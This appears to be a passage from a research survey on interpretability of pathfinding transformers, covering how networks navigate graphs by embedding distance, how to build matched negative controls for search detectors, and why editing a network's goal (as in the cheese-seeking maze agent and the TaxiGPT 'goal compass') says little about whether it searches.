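Poveda (2026), in *Geometric Memory Reproduction*, repeated the main experiment on a star with ten arms. The network got about 60% of the paths right, but none when its embeddings were frozen. However, with frozen embeddings it had learned only 0.5% of the edges, so its failure isn't evidence about how it would have combined edges into paths.

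Nobody knows why transformers favor a geometry of embeddings over a table of edges. On small graphs, the table can form in as few as two training steps, while the geometry takes a hundred or more, and for a star graph the table isn't much larger than the geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace part of the explanation to eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, which very simple networks tend to learn. They suspect that transformers mix the geometry with a table of edges, and they don't know how to separate the two in a deep network. Since the table tends to form first, a description of how a network stores the graph at one checkpoint may be wrong for another.

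### Grids and chains

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* also uses memorised graphs, but its four-layer networks predict only whether a path leads from one vertex to another. They were trained on most pairs of vertices, labelled with the correct answer, and tested on the rest.

The paper defines a k-dimensional grid graph as one where each vertex can be assigned k coordinates so that a path leads from u to v exactly when none of v's coordinates is smaller than u's. In two dimensions, a path leads from (1,1) to (3,2), but not from (1,3) to (3,2), because the second coordinate would decrease. A network that learns these coordinates can tell whether a path connects a new pair of vertices by subtracting their coordinates, without following any edges.

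The networks were nearly perfect on two-dimensional grids of 50 to 800 vertices. With 100 vertices, they did much worse on five-dimensional grids than on one-dimensional ones. Accuracy improved more with larger graphs than with larger networks. The networks failed on chains only when the graph had many short ones. On graphs made of ten separate chains, accuracy was about 60% with 50 vertices, 80% with 100, and close to 100% with 200 or more.

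The paper's explanation is that separate chains have no simple low-dimensional embedding. It correctly points out that one coordinate isn't enough for the chains A→B→C and D→E→F. But two are:

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,4) | (2,5) | (3,6) | (4,1) | (5,2) | (6,3) |

Both coordinates rise along each chain, and moving from one chain to another always lowers one coordinate. The same arrangement works for any number of chains, so graphs made of these chains are two-dimensional grid graphs by the paper's definition, like the ones the networks learned easily.

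A shortage of examples is a better explanation, and the paper suggests the same reason for the improvement on longer chains. Ten chains of ten vertices contain 450 connected pairs, while a 10×10 grid contains 2,925. The networks may still have learned coordinates for the grids, but the paper didn't examine their embeddings, so these networks can't yet serve as known examples of navigation by distance.

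### Whether this counts as search

Arguably, these networks don't search, because they don't seem to explore anything when they produce a path. Spectral Line Navigation never represents what lies beyond the next edge and never has to abandon a route. When a network has memorised a graph, it has already learned how distant vertices relate during training, and it only retrieves that information to produce a path.

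However, the choice of next step depends on the goal and, through the coordinates, on the whole graph. The networks that memorised a graph can handle goals they weren't trained on, and the network in *Spectral Journey* can also handle new graphs. That network must therefore compute the coordinates during the forward pass, but the paper doesn't explain how one layer does this.

That computation may be related to path merging. The connectivity algorithm described by Ye and colleagues is equivalent to computing powers of the adjacency matrix, the table of which vertices share an edge. High powers of this matrix contain information about distant connections and are dominated by its leading eigenvectors. An embedding built from these eigenvectors therefore approximates the information that path merging stores as sets.

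Spectral Line Navigation does not meet the narrow definition of search, which requires a network to compare alternative moves by where they lead. It compares the edges at the current vertex by their estimated distance to the goal, which shouldn't be enough. One could argue that this distance measures where the edges lead, but by the same argument, stepping to the open maze cell nearest the target would count as search, even though it is a plain heuristic.

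The wide definition requires movement along the edges of the given graph towards the goal. The verdict depends on whether one considers a single forward pass or the whole written path:

| Network, if the proposed account is right | Narrow | Wide, one forward pass | Wide, whole written path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, graph in the prompt | No | No, unless the first layer follows edges | Yes |
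| Khona and colleagues, memorised graph | No | No | Yes, if a memorised graph counts as given |
| Noroozizadeh and colleagues, first vertex only | No | No | No path to judge |
| Grid connectivity | No | No | No path to judge |

These networks could therefore serve as difficult negative controls for detectors of search within a forward pass. A probe might well decode the distance to the goal from their activations, and a detector that treats this as a sign of search would give a false positive.

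They also weaken the test proposed for maze networks, which opens a distant wall and checks whether the next move changes. Changing one edge can shift every node's coordinates, so a network that navigates by distance in the embedding could pass that test too. Graphs on which the embedding ranks the next moves in the wrong order would better distinguish the two methods. A network that follows the graph's edges accurately should still choose the shortest path, while one that relies on the embedding should make the predicted mistake.

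## Memorising and heuristic-only networks as negative controls

Networks that navigate by distance in an embedding might make good negative controls, but their mechanisms are still uncertain. Researchers could instead deliberately build a network that doesn't search. Saparov and colleagues tested their path-merging method on an untrained network, but that is too easy a control. It had learned nothing about edges, goals or vertex names, so a detector that responds to any effect of training would also have distinguished it from their trained networks.

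A more useful control has the same architecture as the searching network, does the same task and is equally accurate on ordinary test problems, so that only the algorithm differs. If a detector flags the searching network but not the control, training and accuracy can't explain the difference.

### What random weights can rule out

Random networks are still worth including, because some interpretability methods fail to distinguish them from trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In many settings, automatic explanations of the features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. A more targeted measure did differ between the two. Most features in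 the random networks responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the deeper layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range.

The method of randomising also mattered. When the researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, the results were closer to the trained model's than those from its original starting weights. A copy of the searcher randomised this way is therefore a slightly harder control than a newly initialised network. It may still be an easy control for pathfinding, because earlier work on chess games, cited by Heap and colleagues, found that autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

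*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using many random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. With one random network, p can't be lower than 0.5, however many problems the researchers try on it. It takes 19 to reach 0.05. Even a very small p would show only that the result doesn't come from random computation. To test a claim about search, the B networks would have to be trained ones that use heuristics.

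### Three recipes

| Control | How to make it | Sign that it worked | Where to compare it with a searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | Train for a long time on few graphs | Perfect on training graphs, at chance on new ones | On the memoriser's training graphs |
| Neighbour picker | Stop training when accuracy levels off at 1/k on stars with k arms | Always names a neighbour of the start, and the right one 1/k of the time | On any stars, though accuracy will differ |
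| Degree counter | Train on graphs where well-connected vertices are usually joined | Accurate on ordinary graphs, with the predicted mistakes on unusual ones | On ordinary graphs |

Only the degree counter can match a searcher's ordinary test accuracy. The memoriser can match the searcher only on graphs it has memorised, but that is enough for many tests.

Xu and colleagues produced memorising networks by accident when they trained an eight-layer transformer on 100,000 star graphs for 500 epochs. When the arms had four edges, the training loss kept falling while the loss on new graphs began to rise, and accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance (1/k). For a clean control, a researcher could use fewer graphs or train for longer, until the network gets every training graph right. Renaming the vertices of those graphs would also test the network, because one that searches will still solve them,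 while one that has memorised them should drop to chance.

The same experiments include a close to matched pair of networks. On star graphs with two arms of four edges, the network trained only on answers had a skill score of 0.02, while the one that first learned from written traces scored 0.99. Researchers could test a detector by running it on both networks with the graphs that the weaker one memorised. The stronger network probably traces back from the goal internally, but researchers would have to confirm this before using it as a positive control.

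The number of training graphs small enough to make a network memorise will depend on the network. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises a critical diversity of training tasks, above which a network settles on a general solution without memorising the tasks first. It also scores memorisation separately for each task, by checking whether the network does better on that task than the general solution would. The paper isn't about pathfinding, but one could take a similar approach by training a series of networks on increasing numbers of graphs and choosing one well below the point where memorisation gives way to a general solution.

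A network that has memorised a graph is not necessarily a negative control, because it may not have memorised the answers. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025), transformers trained on pieces of a single ten-vertex graph soon learned the whole graph. Given only a start and an end, and no edges, they found correct paths 100% of the time. Such a network doesn't use the prompt's edge list, but it may still combine memorised edges into routes, or use the kind of embedding that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found.

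The neighbour picker is the first of the two training stages that Xu and colleagues observed. They measured the share of the final position's attention to edges that went to edges on the correct path. In the networks that failed on four-edge arms, this share was 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for two, three, four, five and ten arms. This is almost exactly 1/k for k arms, so these networks gave the correct arm no special attention. However, this measure can't identify a neighbour picker when there are two arms, because the network that succeeded on three-edge arms also had a share of about one half in that case.

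Low accuracy alone isn't enough either. With ten arms of four edges, the network never completed this stage and was right only about 4% of the time, below the 10% expected from picking a neighbour at random.

A convenient way to get a pair is to save the network just before and just after its accuracy jumps from 1/k to nearly 100% on three-edge arms. The two checkpoints share their architecture, training graphs and starting weights, but a detector could separate them by confidence alone, because a neighbour picker has to spread its probability over k vertices while a searcher can put nearly all of it on one.

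### The degree counter on four vertices

The best-understood heuristic in this area comes from work by Ye and colleagues on networks that predict whether a path connects each pair of vertices in an undirected graph. Their theory covers a simplified transformer that has no MLPs and in which each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it.

The network receives the adjacency matrix M, which has a 1 for every pair of vertices that share an edge, a 1 for each vertex paired with itself, and 0 everywhere else. It starts from h = [I, M], where I is the identity matrix, and each layer computes

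Attention(h) = (1/n) ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

for a graph of n vertices. The matrix W contains the layer's weights. Suppose these weights are never negative and the layer treats all vertices alike, whatever their names. The paper proves that W must then have the form

W = A⊗I + B⊗J

where J is a matrix of ones, and A and B are small matrices of learned numbers. The symbol ⊗ means that each number in A multiplies its own copy of I, and each number in B its own copy of J. In a one-layer network for eight vertices, W has 256 entries, but this form leaves only eight numbers to learn.

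The A part multiplies adjacency matrices. One of the products is M², which counts the two-step walks between each pair of vertices, including walks that stay in place for a step. A positive entry means that the vertices are at most two edges apart. The B part contains M J M, whose entry for each pair is the product of the two vertices' degrees. A vertex's degree here is its number of edges plus one, because M has an extra 1 on the diagonal.

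The two graphs below share four vertices, w, x, y and z. The first has the edges w–x and x–y, and z has no edges. The second has the edges w–x and y–z.

| Pair | First graph: M² | First graph: degree product | Second graph: M² | Second graph: degree product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, x | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| x, y | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| w, y | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| w, z | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| x, z | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
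| y, z | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In both graphs, M² is positive for exactly the pairs that a path connects. In the first graph, a network that labels a pair connected when its degree product is above 3.5 also gets every pair right. In the second graph, the same rule labels all six pairs connected and is wrong about four. Degrees predict connectivity well in many random graphs because most high-degree vertices belong to the same large component, but they contain no information about which component a vertex is in.

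### How far the edge-following part reaches

The reach triples because the first layer multiplies M² by the M already in h, which gives M³. If the residual stream contains Mᵐ, the next layer can produce M²ᵐ × Mᵐ = M³ᵐ. Ye and colleagues call the resulting limit, 3^L edges for L layers, the network's capacity. They compare it with the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two vertices joined by a path.

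They also prove that the limit is exact. For any choice of non-negative weights, the network gets some graph of diameter 3^L + 1 wrong, provided the graph has enough vertices (23 is sufficient for two layers). Trained networks hit the same limit even though their weights could become negative. Two-layer networks on 24-vertex graphs were at least 99% accurate for pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks on 64-vertex graphs for pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances.

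### Why distant pairs strengthen the shortcut

Whether training strengthens the degree-counting part depends on the sign of

α × average of [ Σ Dᵢⱼ over unconnected pairs − Σ ((1 − pᵢⱼ)/pᵢⱼ) Dᵢⱼ over connected pairs ]

Dᵢⱼ is how much strengthening the degree-counting part would raise the score of the pair i and j, pᵢⱼ is the network's current probability that they are connected, and α is a positive constant. If the result is positive, strengthening the degree-counting part would increase the loss, so training weakens that part.

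The factor (1 − p)/p makes badly predicted connected pairs dominate. If the network gives a connected pair a probability of 0.99, the pair has a weight of about 0.01. At a probability of 0.1, the weight is 9, and the pair can outweigh nine unconnected pairs. If two connected vertices are further apart than the network's capacity, the edge-following part gives them a score of zero. Only the degree-counting part can raise that score, so these pairs keep strengthening that part.

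The formula also explains why both parts grow at first, since nearly all connected pairs start with low probabilities. In the one-layer network, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, disconnected graphs within capacity weaken the degree-counting part because it treats separate components as connected, while connected graphs beyond capacity strengthen it.

### The matched pair

Ye and colleagues trained a matched pair of ordinary two-layer transformers on 20-vertex random graphs. One training set included graphs of diameter above 9 and the other excluded them. Both networks have one attention head per layer and a width of 512. The unrestricted network was trained on a billion graphs, each used once. There are more than 10⁵⁷ possible graphs on 20 vertices, so memorisation can't explain its near-perfect results on new ones.

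Only the restricted network generalised to two separate ten-vertex chains; the other network scored close to zero. The restricted network also did better on two separate cliques. Connected vertices in both tests are at most nine edges apart, so both networks had enough layers for the task.

This pair is the closest to the ideal. Both networks have the same architecture and do the same task, and researchers can compare them on ordinary random graphs within capacity, where the restricted network should also be accurate. Because the networks output only whether a path exists, not a route, they are better for testing detectors of edge-following than detectors of move comparison.

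The explanation for this difference is less certain than the result. The theorem about graphs beyond capacity covers connected graphs, but a 20-vertex graph with an edge probability of 8% has, on average, about four vertices with no edges, so nearly all the training graphs must have been disconnected. For disconnected graphs, the theory shows only that the result depends on the balance between penalties and rewards.

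Deeper networks also failed on the chains and cliques when trained without the restriction. A three-layer network has a capacity of 27, and no graph on 20 vertices has a diameter above 19, so graphs beyond capacity can't have been the cause. Other experiments in the paper suggest that a deep network may fail because it sees too few graphs that need its full capacity. One-layer networks, whose capacity is 3, learned the general method best when the maximum diameter of their training graphs was also 3. With a maximum of 2 they failed on longer chains, and with a maximum of 4 they struggled on both short and long chains.

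The most serious problem with using the unrestricted network as a control is that it doesn't rely only on counting degrees. On random graphs, it too becomes unreliable for pairs more than nine edges apart. A rule based on degrees alone should not break down at that distance, so the network must follow edges at least part of the time. The team scored a graph as correct only if every pair was right, so a score near zero could come from a few wrong pairs per graph. A detector that flags this network as searching may therefore be correct.

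Fixing A at zero and training only B could give a purer control in the simplified transformer. The network's input would still include M, which records which vertices share an edge, but the network couldn't match vertices through shared neighbours. It would probably be less accurate on sparse graphs, so a fair comparison would need denser ones.

For networks that choose a route, one could instead add a shortcut to the training data. A copy of the searcher could train on balanced graphs altered so that the correct first vertex always has the most outgoing edges. Both networks should then be accurate on the altered graphs, but only the original searcher should be accurate when a wrong neighbour has the most edges. The stars with unshuffled arms are an accidental version of this design, because networks can solve them by counting positions.

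### Networks with a measured mixture

To measure how much of each part a simplified transformer contains after training, Ye and colleagues find the A and B that fit its weights best and calculate

share of the edge-following part = ⟨W, A⊗I⟩ / ‖W‖²

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices, and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. The share of the degree-counting part uses B⊗J in the same way. If the two parts fit W perfectly, the shares add up to 1.

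A simple example is a single 8 × 8 block of weights equal to I + 0.1J. Its diagonal entries are 1.1 and the others are 0.1, so ‖W‖² is 10.24. The edge-following share is 8.8/10.24, or 86%, and the degree-counting share is 14%. These are shares of the weights, so the network doesn't necessarily use degrees for 14% of its answers.

The team then varied the proportion of training graphs that exceeded the network's capacity. With no such graphs, the edge-following share in a one-layer network rose to nearly 100%. With a small proportion, the degree-counting part remained in the weights, but the network still solved every pair of chains as long as the edge-following share stayed above roughly 90%. With a larger proportion, the network relied increasingly on degrees and began to fail.

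Such a series is more informative than a pair of networks with yes-or-no labels. Networks with shares of 92% and 99% give the same answers on the chains, but a detector sensitive to the internal computation might distinguish them. The shares are also computed directly from the weights, without probes or patching, which largely avoids the circularity problem. However, the networks are unrealistic because they have one layer and no MLPs, and can reach only three edges. A detector designed for ordinary transformers may need changes before it can run on them.

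### How negative controls go wrong

A network can search and still give the wrong answer. Some of the language models that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned scored well below chance on longer arms, and so below a neighbour picker, because they stopped their backward trace too early. Researchers should therefore check which wrong answers a proposed control gives. A neighbour picker's mistakes are other neighbours of the start. If the control's mistakes are mostly vertices further along the correct arm, it is a partial searcher and belongs with the positive controls under the wide definition.

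A heuristic can also be correct on the whole test set, as the degree rule is on the first four-vertex graph, and adding more graphs of the same kind won't distinguish it from search. On graphs where the heuristic and the search disagree, a wrong answer that matches the heuristic's is good evidence that the network uses the heuristic. A wrong answer that doesn't match may have another cause, such as a distance that was rare in training. The one-layer networks trained on diameters up to 2 failed on longer chains even though they had learned a method that worked at shorter distances. A researcher who looked only at the long chains could mistake them for degree counters.

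Memorisers may not stay memorisers as training continues. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) traces the term grokking to a 2022 paper by Power and colleagues, which showed that networks could move beyond superficial patterns to general reasoning if trained long enough. The usual sign is that test accuracy rises long after training accuracy has reached its maximum. Long training on few graphs produces a memoriser, but these conditions are close to those that produce grokking, so a network that is a good negative control at one checkpoint may be a searcher at a later one.

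Test accuracy can also lag behind changes inside the network. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that answer questions by combining two facts. The circuit for combining facts formed early in training, for the facts that often appeared in combinations. The network could answer questions about the remaining facts only after later training gradually brought them into the same circuit, so it failed the test for much of its training despite already containing the general mechanism. The same could happen in a pathfinding network shortly before its accuracy jumps, so checkpoints from just before the jump may be unreliable negative controls. An earlier checkpoint, from the middle of the plateau at 1/k, is probably safer.

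Networks also do not always move away from one solution as they approach the other. In the linear regression tasks of *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), some networks moved closer to both the memorising solution and the general one during training, even when the training tasks were diverse enough for the general solution to prevail. A researcher who measured only the distance to the general solution would miss the growing memorisation.

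Further training can also make a network worse at finding paths. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) describes transformers that found paths through a memorised graph almost perfectly, then became steadily less accurate as training continued, increasingly naming vertices several edges away as if they were neighbours. A label such as "memoriser" or "searcher" should therefore apply only to a single saved checkpoint, and a researcher who trains the network further has to repeat the checks.

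## Why changing the goal in the prompt says little about retargetability

A researcher could test for search by changing a network's goal instead of comparing the network with matched controls. A system that searches should apply the same problem-solving to the new goal, while a system that relies on memorised answers or a narrow rule should not. Researchers call this property retargetability. This is a reasonable test for some systems, but pathfinding networks get their goal from the prompt and are trained on many goals, so almost any network that solves the task will follow a new one.

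### The proposal and its critics

The idea comes from two forum posts. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposed using retargetability to align an AI. Researchers with good enough interpretability tools would find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. They would then find its search process and make that concept the goal. If this worked, it wouldn't matter if training had produced the wrong goal. Researchers would still have to choose the right concept, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

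The follow-up post, Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan for it. One example is A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm that extends the most promising partial routes first and accepts any start and end point in a graph. Wentworth expects training to produce such processes because search is recursive. Planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves planning one from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and a single procedure that accepts any destination is more compact than a separate procedure for each.

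Commenters on the first post doubted that trained systems would contain a search process that researchers could retarget. One argued that a system can practically consider only a few plans, so most of the work is in generating good ones, and the heuristics that do this may be specific to the old goal. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose search could in principle pursue a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But Stockfish relies for its speed on heuristics that estimate whether a move helps to win, and its table of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal.

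Wentworth answers that heuristics usually depend on the environment and much less on the goal. A maze solver, for example, can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a rough estimate of how far away any target is. The maze and Stockfish examples are both fair, and they probably differ because of how the systems developed. Stockfish has only ever had the goal of winning, while a system that has to reach many different goals needs heuristics that work for all of them.

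A goal may also lie partly outside the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a hypothetical mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A researcher looking inside this mouse for a representation of cheese would find none to replace.

*Finding Backward Chaining Circuits in Transformers* (2024), a summary of the work on the tree network, presents graph search as a simpler and better-understood version of what Wentworth describes. But these networks can't settle the argument about goal-specific heuristics, because their training already required them to handle many goals.

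### A new goal on a five-arm star

Suppose a prompt lists a star graph with start node 0 and five arms of three edges each, and a researcher changes only the goal token.

| Goal | Climb from the goal | Entry in a lookup table | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 7, 12 | this graph, goal 3: answer 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 9, 14, 5 | this graph, goal 9: answer 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6, 11, 1 | this graph, goal 6: answer 1 | 1 |
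| 15 | 15, 2, 8 | this graph, goal 15: answer 8 | 8 |
| 13 | 13, 4, 10 | this graph, goal 13: answer 10 | 10 |

When the goal in the prompt changes, a network that traces the path back from the goal changes its answer correctly every time. So does a lookup table with one entry for each combination of graph and goal. For 1,000 memorised stars with five possible goals each, the table needs only 5,000 entries. A network that navigates by distance in an embedding also answers correctly if the embedding places each arm's vertices close together.

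A network's success when the goal in the prompt is changed follows almost entirely from its ordinary accuracy. If a network gets a share ε of its test problems wrong, and the problems with swapped goals come from the same distribution, it must get both versions right at least 1 − 2ε of the time. The tree network is 99.7% accurate, so it must follow a changed goal on at least 99.4% of trees.

The table fails on graphs it doesn't contain. There are 16!/5!, or about 170 billion, different stars of this shape with the same 16 names, so no realistic table covers them all. An ordinary test on new graphs would reveal this failure without changing the goal. If each training graph appeared with only one goal, the table would also fail when the goal was swapped, but only because the swap creates a problem that isn't in the table.

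The swap does rule out rules that ignore the goal, such as counting edges or picking a neighbour of the start at random.

### Four harder tests

Harder tests change the goal in ways that training did not cover. The table gives the likely results for a searcher, a memoriser, and an embedding network (one that navigates by distance in an embedding).

| Test | Searcher | Memoriser | Embedding network |
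|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the internal copy of the goal midway | Follows the new goal if it still needs the copy | Follows it on memorised graphs if the edit comes before the lookup | Follows it if the edit comes before it compares distances |
| Use one edit rule on all graphs | Follows the new goal on new graphs too | Fails on new graphs and may fail on memorised ones | Depends on whether the edit changes the goal's name or its coordinates |
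| Ask for a kind of goal never trained | May succeed | Fails, or blends two stored answers | May succeed by moving towards or away from a point |
| Train with a fixed, unstated goal, then change it | May follow the new goal if its later steps accept any vertex | Has no separate goal to change | May follow it if it has coordinates for the whole graph |

In the star example, the researcher can leave vertex 3 as the goal in the prompt but replace the network's internal copy of the goal with a copy of vertex 9. A network that relies on the internal copy should now answer 5. The effect may depend on the layer at which the edit is made. A network that climbs from the goal uses the copy only in its first step, so a later edit may do nothing. A network that merges sets of reachable vertices may not need the goal until it picks a move, so a later edit may still work. The last layer at which the edit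 works is therefore a clue to the algorithm, although a memoriser can also pass this test.

Sheshadri and colleagues came close to running this test on their tree network. They patched activations between two runs on the same tree with different goals. Patching at the goal token had a large effect before the first layer but little effect afterwards, because that layer copies the goal to the positions where the network writes its path. Patching at the current path position had a very large effect. But this replaced all the activations at that position, which in later layers include part of the route and perhaps the answer, so only a patch immediately after the first layer is close to changing only the goal.

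A network that searches can also fail this test, because it may read the goal from the prompt again and overwrite the edit. The tree network copies the goal again to each position in its path, so the researcher has to repeat the edit for every move. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, propose that a language model writing code similarly re-reads the task description frequently, compares it with the code so far and works on what remains. They could redirect the model to a different step while it was still writing one by controlling what selected attention heads read from the description.

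**One edit rule for all graphs.** A researcher who designs a new edit for every graph may be supplying part of the solution. A stricter test fixes the rule in advance, for example

h′ = h − g(old goal) + g(new goal)

where h is the activations at the chosen position and g(v) is the average difference that having v as the goal makes there. The researcher calculates g on one set of graphs and tests the rule on another. A searcher that stores the goal separately from the graph should follow the edit. A memoriser will fail on new graphs even without an edit, so the fair comparison uses memorised graphs that the researcher left out when calculating g. The edit will fail on those too if the memoriser has mixed the graph and goal into a single code. In an embedding network that reads each graph from the prompt, the goal's coordinates differ from graph to graph, so a fixed edit can work only before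 the network looks them up.

Some language models have goal representations that work in more than one setting. Sen Sharma and colleagues found 122 attention heads in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B whose combined output represents the next programming step. When they moved this output from a Python context to a C++ one, the model carried out the same step in C++ up to 96% of the time. Another language model judged success and gave credit for partial implementations, so the figure somewhat overstates how often the model completed the step.

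A researcher could also test the network on a new kind of goal. Training usually uses paths to a single vertex, so the researcher could ask for a path to either of two vertices, or for one that avoids a particular vertex. On the star, asking for a path to 3 or 9 is a poor test, because 12 and 5 are both correct answers and a network that blends two memorised answers will look successful. It would be better to put one goal closer than the other and ask for a path to the nearer one.

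Testing avoidance requires a graph with a second route. If the two routes from A to D are A→B→G→D and A→C→H→D, a solver told to avoid G has to choose C. Banning G as an output isn't enough to pass, because G isn't one of the possible first moves. An embedding network could still pass by moving away from G's coordinates, since B is closer to G than C is. Failure also proves little, because a trained network may be able to store only one goal or may be unable to process the new prompt format.

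*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies an image-based agent that collects coloured keys in a maze. When the researcher set the activations for some regions of the maze to zero, the agent reliably stayed out of them, although no wall blocked its way. The edit removed the signal that marked those regions as worth visiting, so it was closer to deleting a target than to making the agent plan a route around an obstacle.

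The test closest to Wentworth's proposal would use a fixed goal that the prompt doesn't state. A researcher could train a tree network to always reach vertex 9, wherever it is in the tree, without naming it in the prompt. If the network has a goal, it would then have to be in the weights. Such a network might still be retargetable because climbing is recursive. Its first step could be specialised to vertex 9, but its later steps start from whichever vertex comes next and have to accept any name. Substituting another vertex where the later steps begin might therefore redirect the climb, though the climb would lose one step. Nobody seems to have tried this experiment.

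*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to change an agent's goals in a more complex setting. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, played Craftax, a game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Linear probes could predict the agent's supposed goals from its activations, but probes on the raw game observations did just as well. Steering with the probes' directions did not change the agent's goals.

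The researcher then fine-tuned copies of the agent on new goals, such as hunting cows, and transplanted some of the changed weights into the original. Between 500 and 50,000 weights were enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned ones. However, each new goal required its own training, so this doesn't show that the agent had a search process that could be given a new target. The post interprets the weights as reflexes tied to particular goals.

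### The cheese-seeking agent

The experiment on a pathfinding network that comes closest to Wentworth's proposal is in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies an image-based agent, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5×5 corner of the maze during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

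About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels. The researchers inspected them visually and found 11 whose positive values marked the location of the cheese. To test these 11, they replaced their activations with those from other mazes and checked the agent's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels also carry some other information.

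To redirect the agent, they set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, at the point that corresponded to a chosen square. This was one number out of 32,768, and the agent often went to the chosen region, even when there was cheese somewhere else. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where the p's are the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to the square. On 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 with the edit to one channel and 0.695 with smaller edits to all eleven.

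These numbers are average probabilities per step, not success rates. An agent has only a 1.3% chance of following a ten-step path with P = 0.647 without a wrong move, and a 2.6% chance with P = 0.695, although it can recover from a wrong move. Redirection was also less likely to succeed the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese to a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers did not find.

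The top-right corner is an example of a fixed, unstated goal. Mini and colleagues subtracted the agent's activations on a maze from its activations on a version of that maze with a reachable square further up in the corner. Adding this difference made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so.

None of this shows that the agent searches. Its choice between the cheese and the corner depended partly on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. If the agent planned its route, only the number of steps should matter. The edits show that the network stores a target's location in an editable form, but a network that simply moves towards nearby cheese could do the same.

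The agent that collects keys shows that editing methods can differ even between similar networks. It had no separate channels for each target. Without edits, it collected the blue key first 93% of the time, but adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. According to the post, such an edit may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses to choose a target.

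### Editing the goal of a transformer

Researchers studying maze transformers have mostly edited the map and kept the goal the same, as Spies and colleagues did when they added and removed connections. UnSearch lists retargeting as a possible project and notes that mazes allow both stated and implied goals.

The best later evidence comes from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), which studied TaxiGPT, a 48-layer transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. The prompt gives an origin and a destination, and the model then writes the turns. The paper found a plane in the model's activations that encodes the compass direction from the current intersection to the destination.

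They set this "goal compass" to a chosen direction before each of up to 12 moves and left the destination in the prompt unchanged. The taxi's overall direction of travel differed from the chosen one by a median of 18.1°. The street layout explains little of this error, since the best legal routes would have been off by only 1.0°. When they removed the compass, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%, while over 99% of the moves remained legal. Removing a random plane had no such effect.

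This edit uses one rule throughout the city, and "go north-east" is a kind of goal that the prompt never states. TaxiGPT therefore passes versions of the first three tests, at least on its one memorised map. But the compass gives only a direction, without a route through the streets. Following it is a heuristic, like moving to the open maze cell nearest the target. The network may also search, but the edit would work even if it didn't, so even the harder tests can't show by themselves that a network searches.

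The goal isn't completely separate from the rest of the network. When Beckmann and colleagues changed only the destination token from a nearby intersection to a distant one, the network's signal for the current position weakened in 86.5% of cases. A different feature detects arrival and makes the taxi stop, so redirecting the compass to a new place probably wouldn't make the taxi stop there.

### A known goal as an answer key

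Changing the goal in the prompt provides little evidence about whether these networks search, but the networks are still useful for testing methods meant to locate goals. Researchers know the goal because they wrote it in the prompt, and in some cases they also know where the network represents it.

In the tree network, a good method should find the copy of the goal that Brinkmann and colleagues identified at the last position after the first layer. Two other kinds of token could mislead a method. The original goal token still carries the goal's name in later layers, so a probe could find it there, but patching the token in those layers has little effect. The register tokens hold subgoals, which don't affect the answer when the real goal is at most four edges away. On these problems, a method that identifies the goal in either kind of token has found information that looks like a goal but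 doesn't direct the network's choice.

Testing a method on networks with several copies of the goal would show whether it finds all of them. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blinded the 122 heads they had identified, the language model's performance stayed largely intact. It fell sharply only when they blinded a broader set of 250. A method that found only the first set would have missed enough of the goal's representation for the model to perform nearly as well without those heads.

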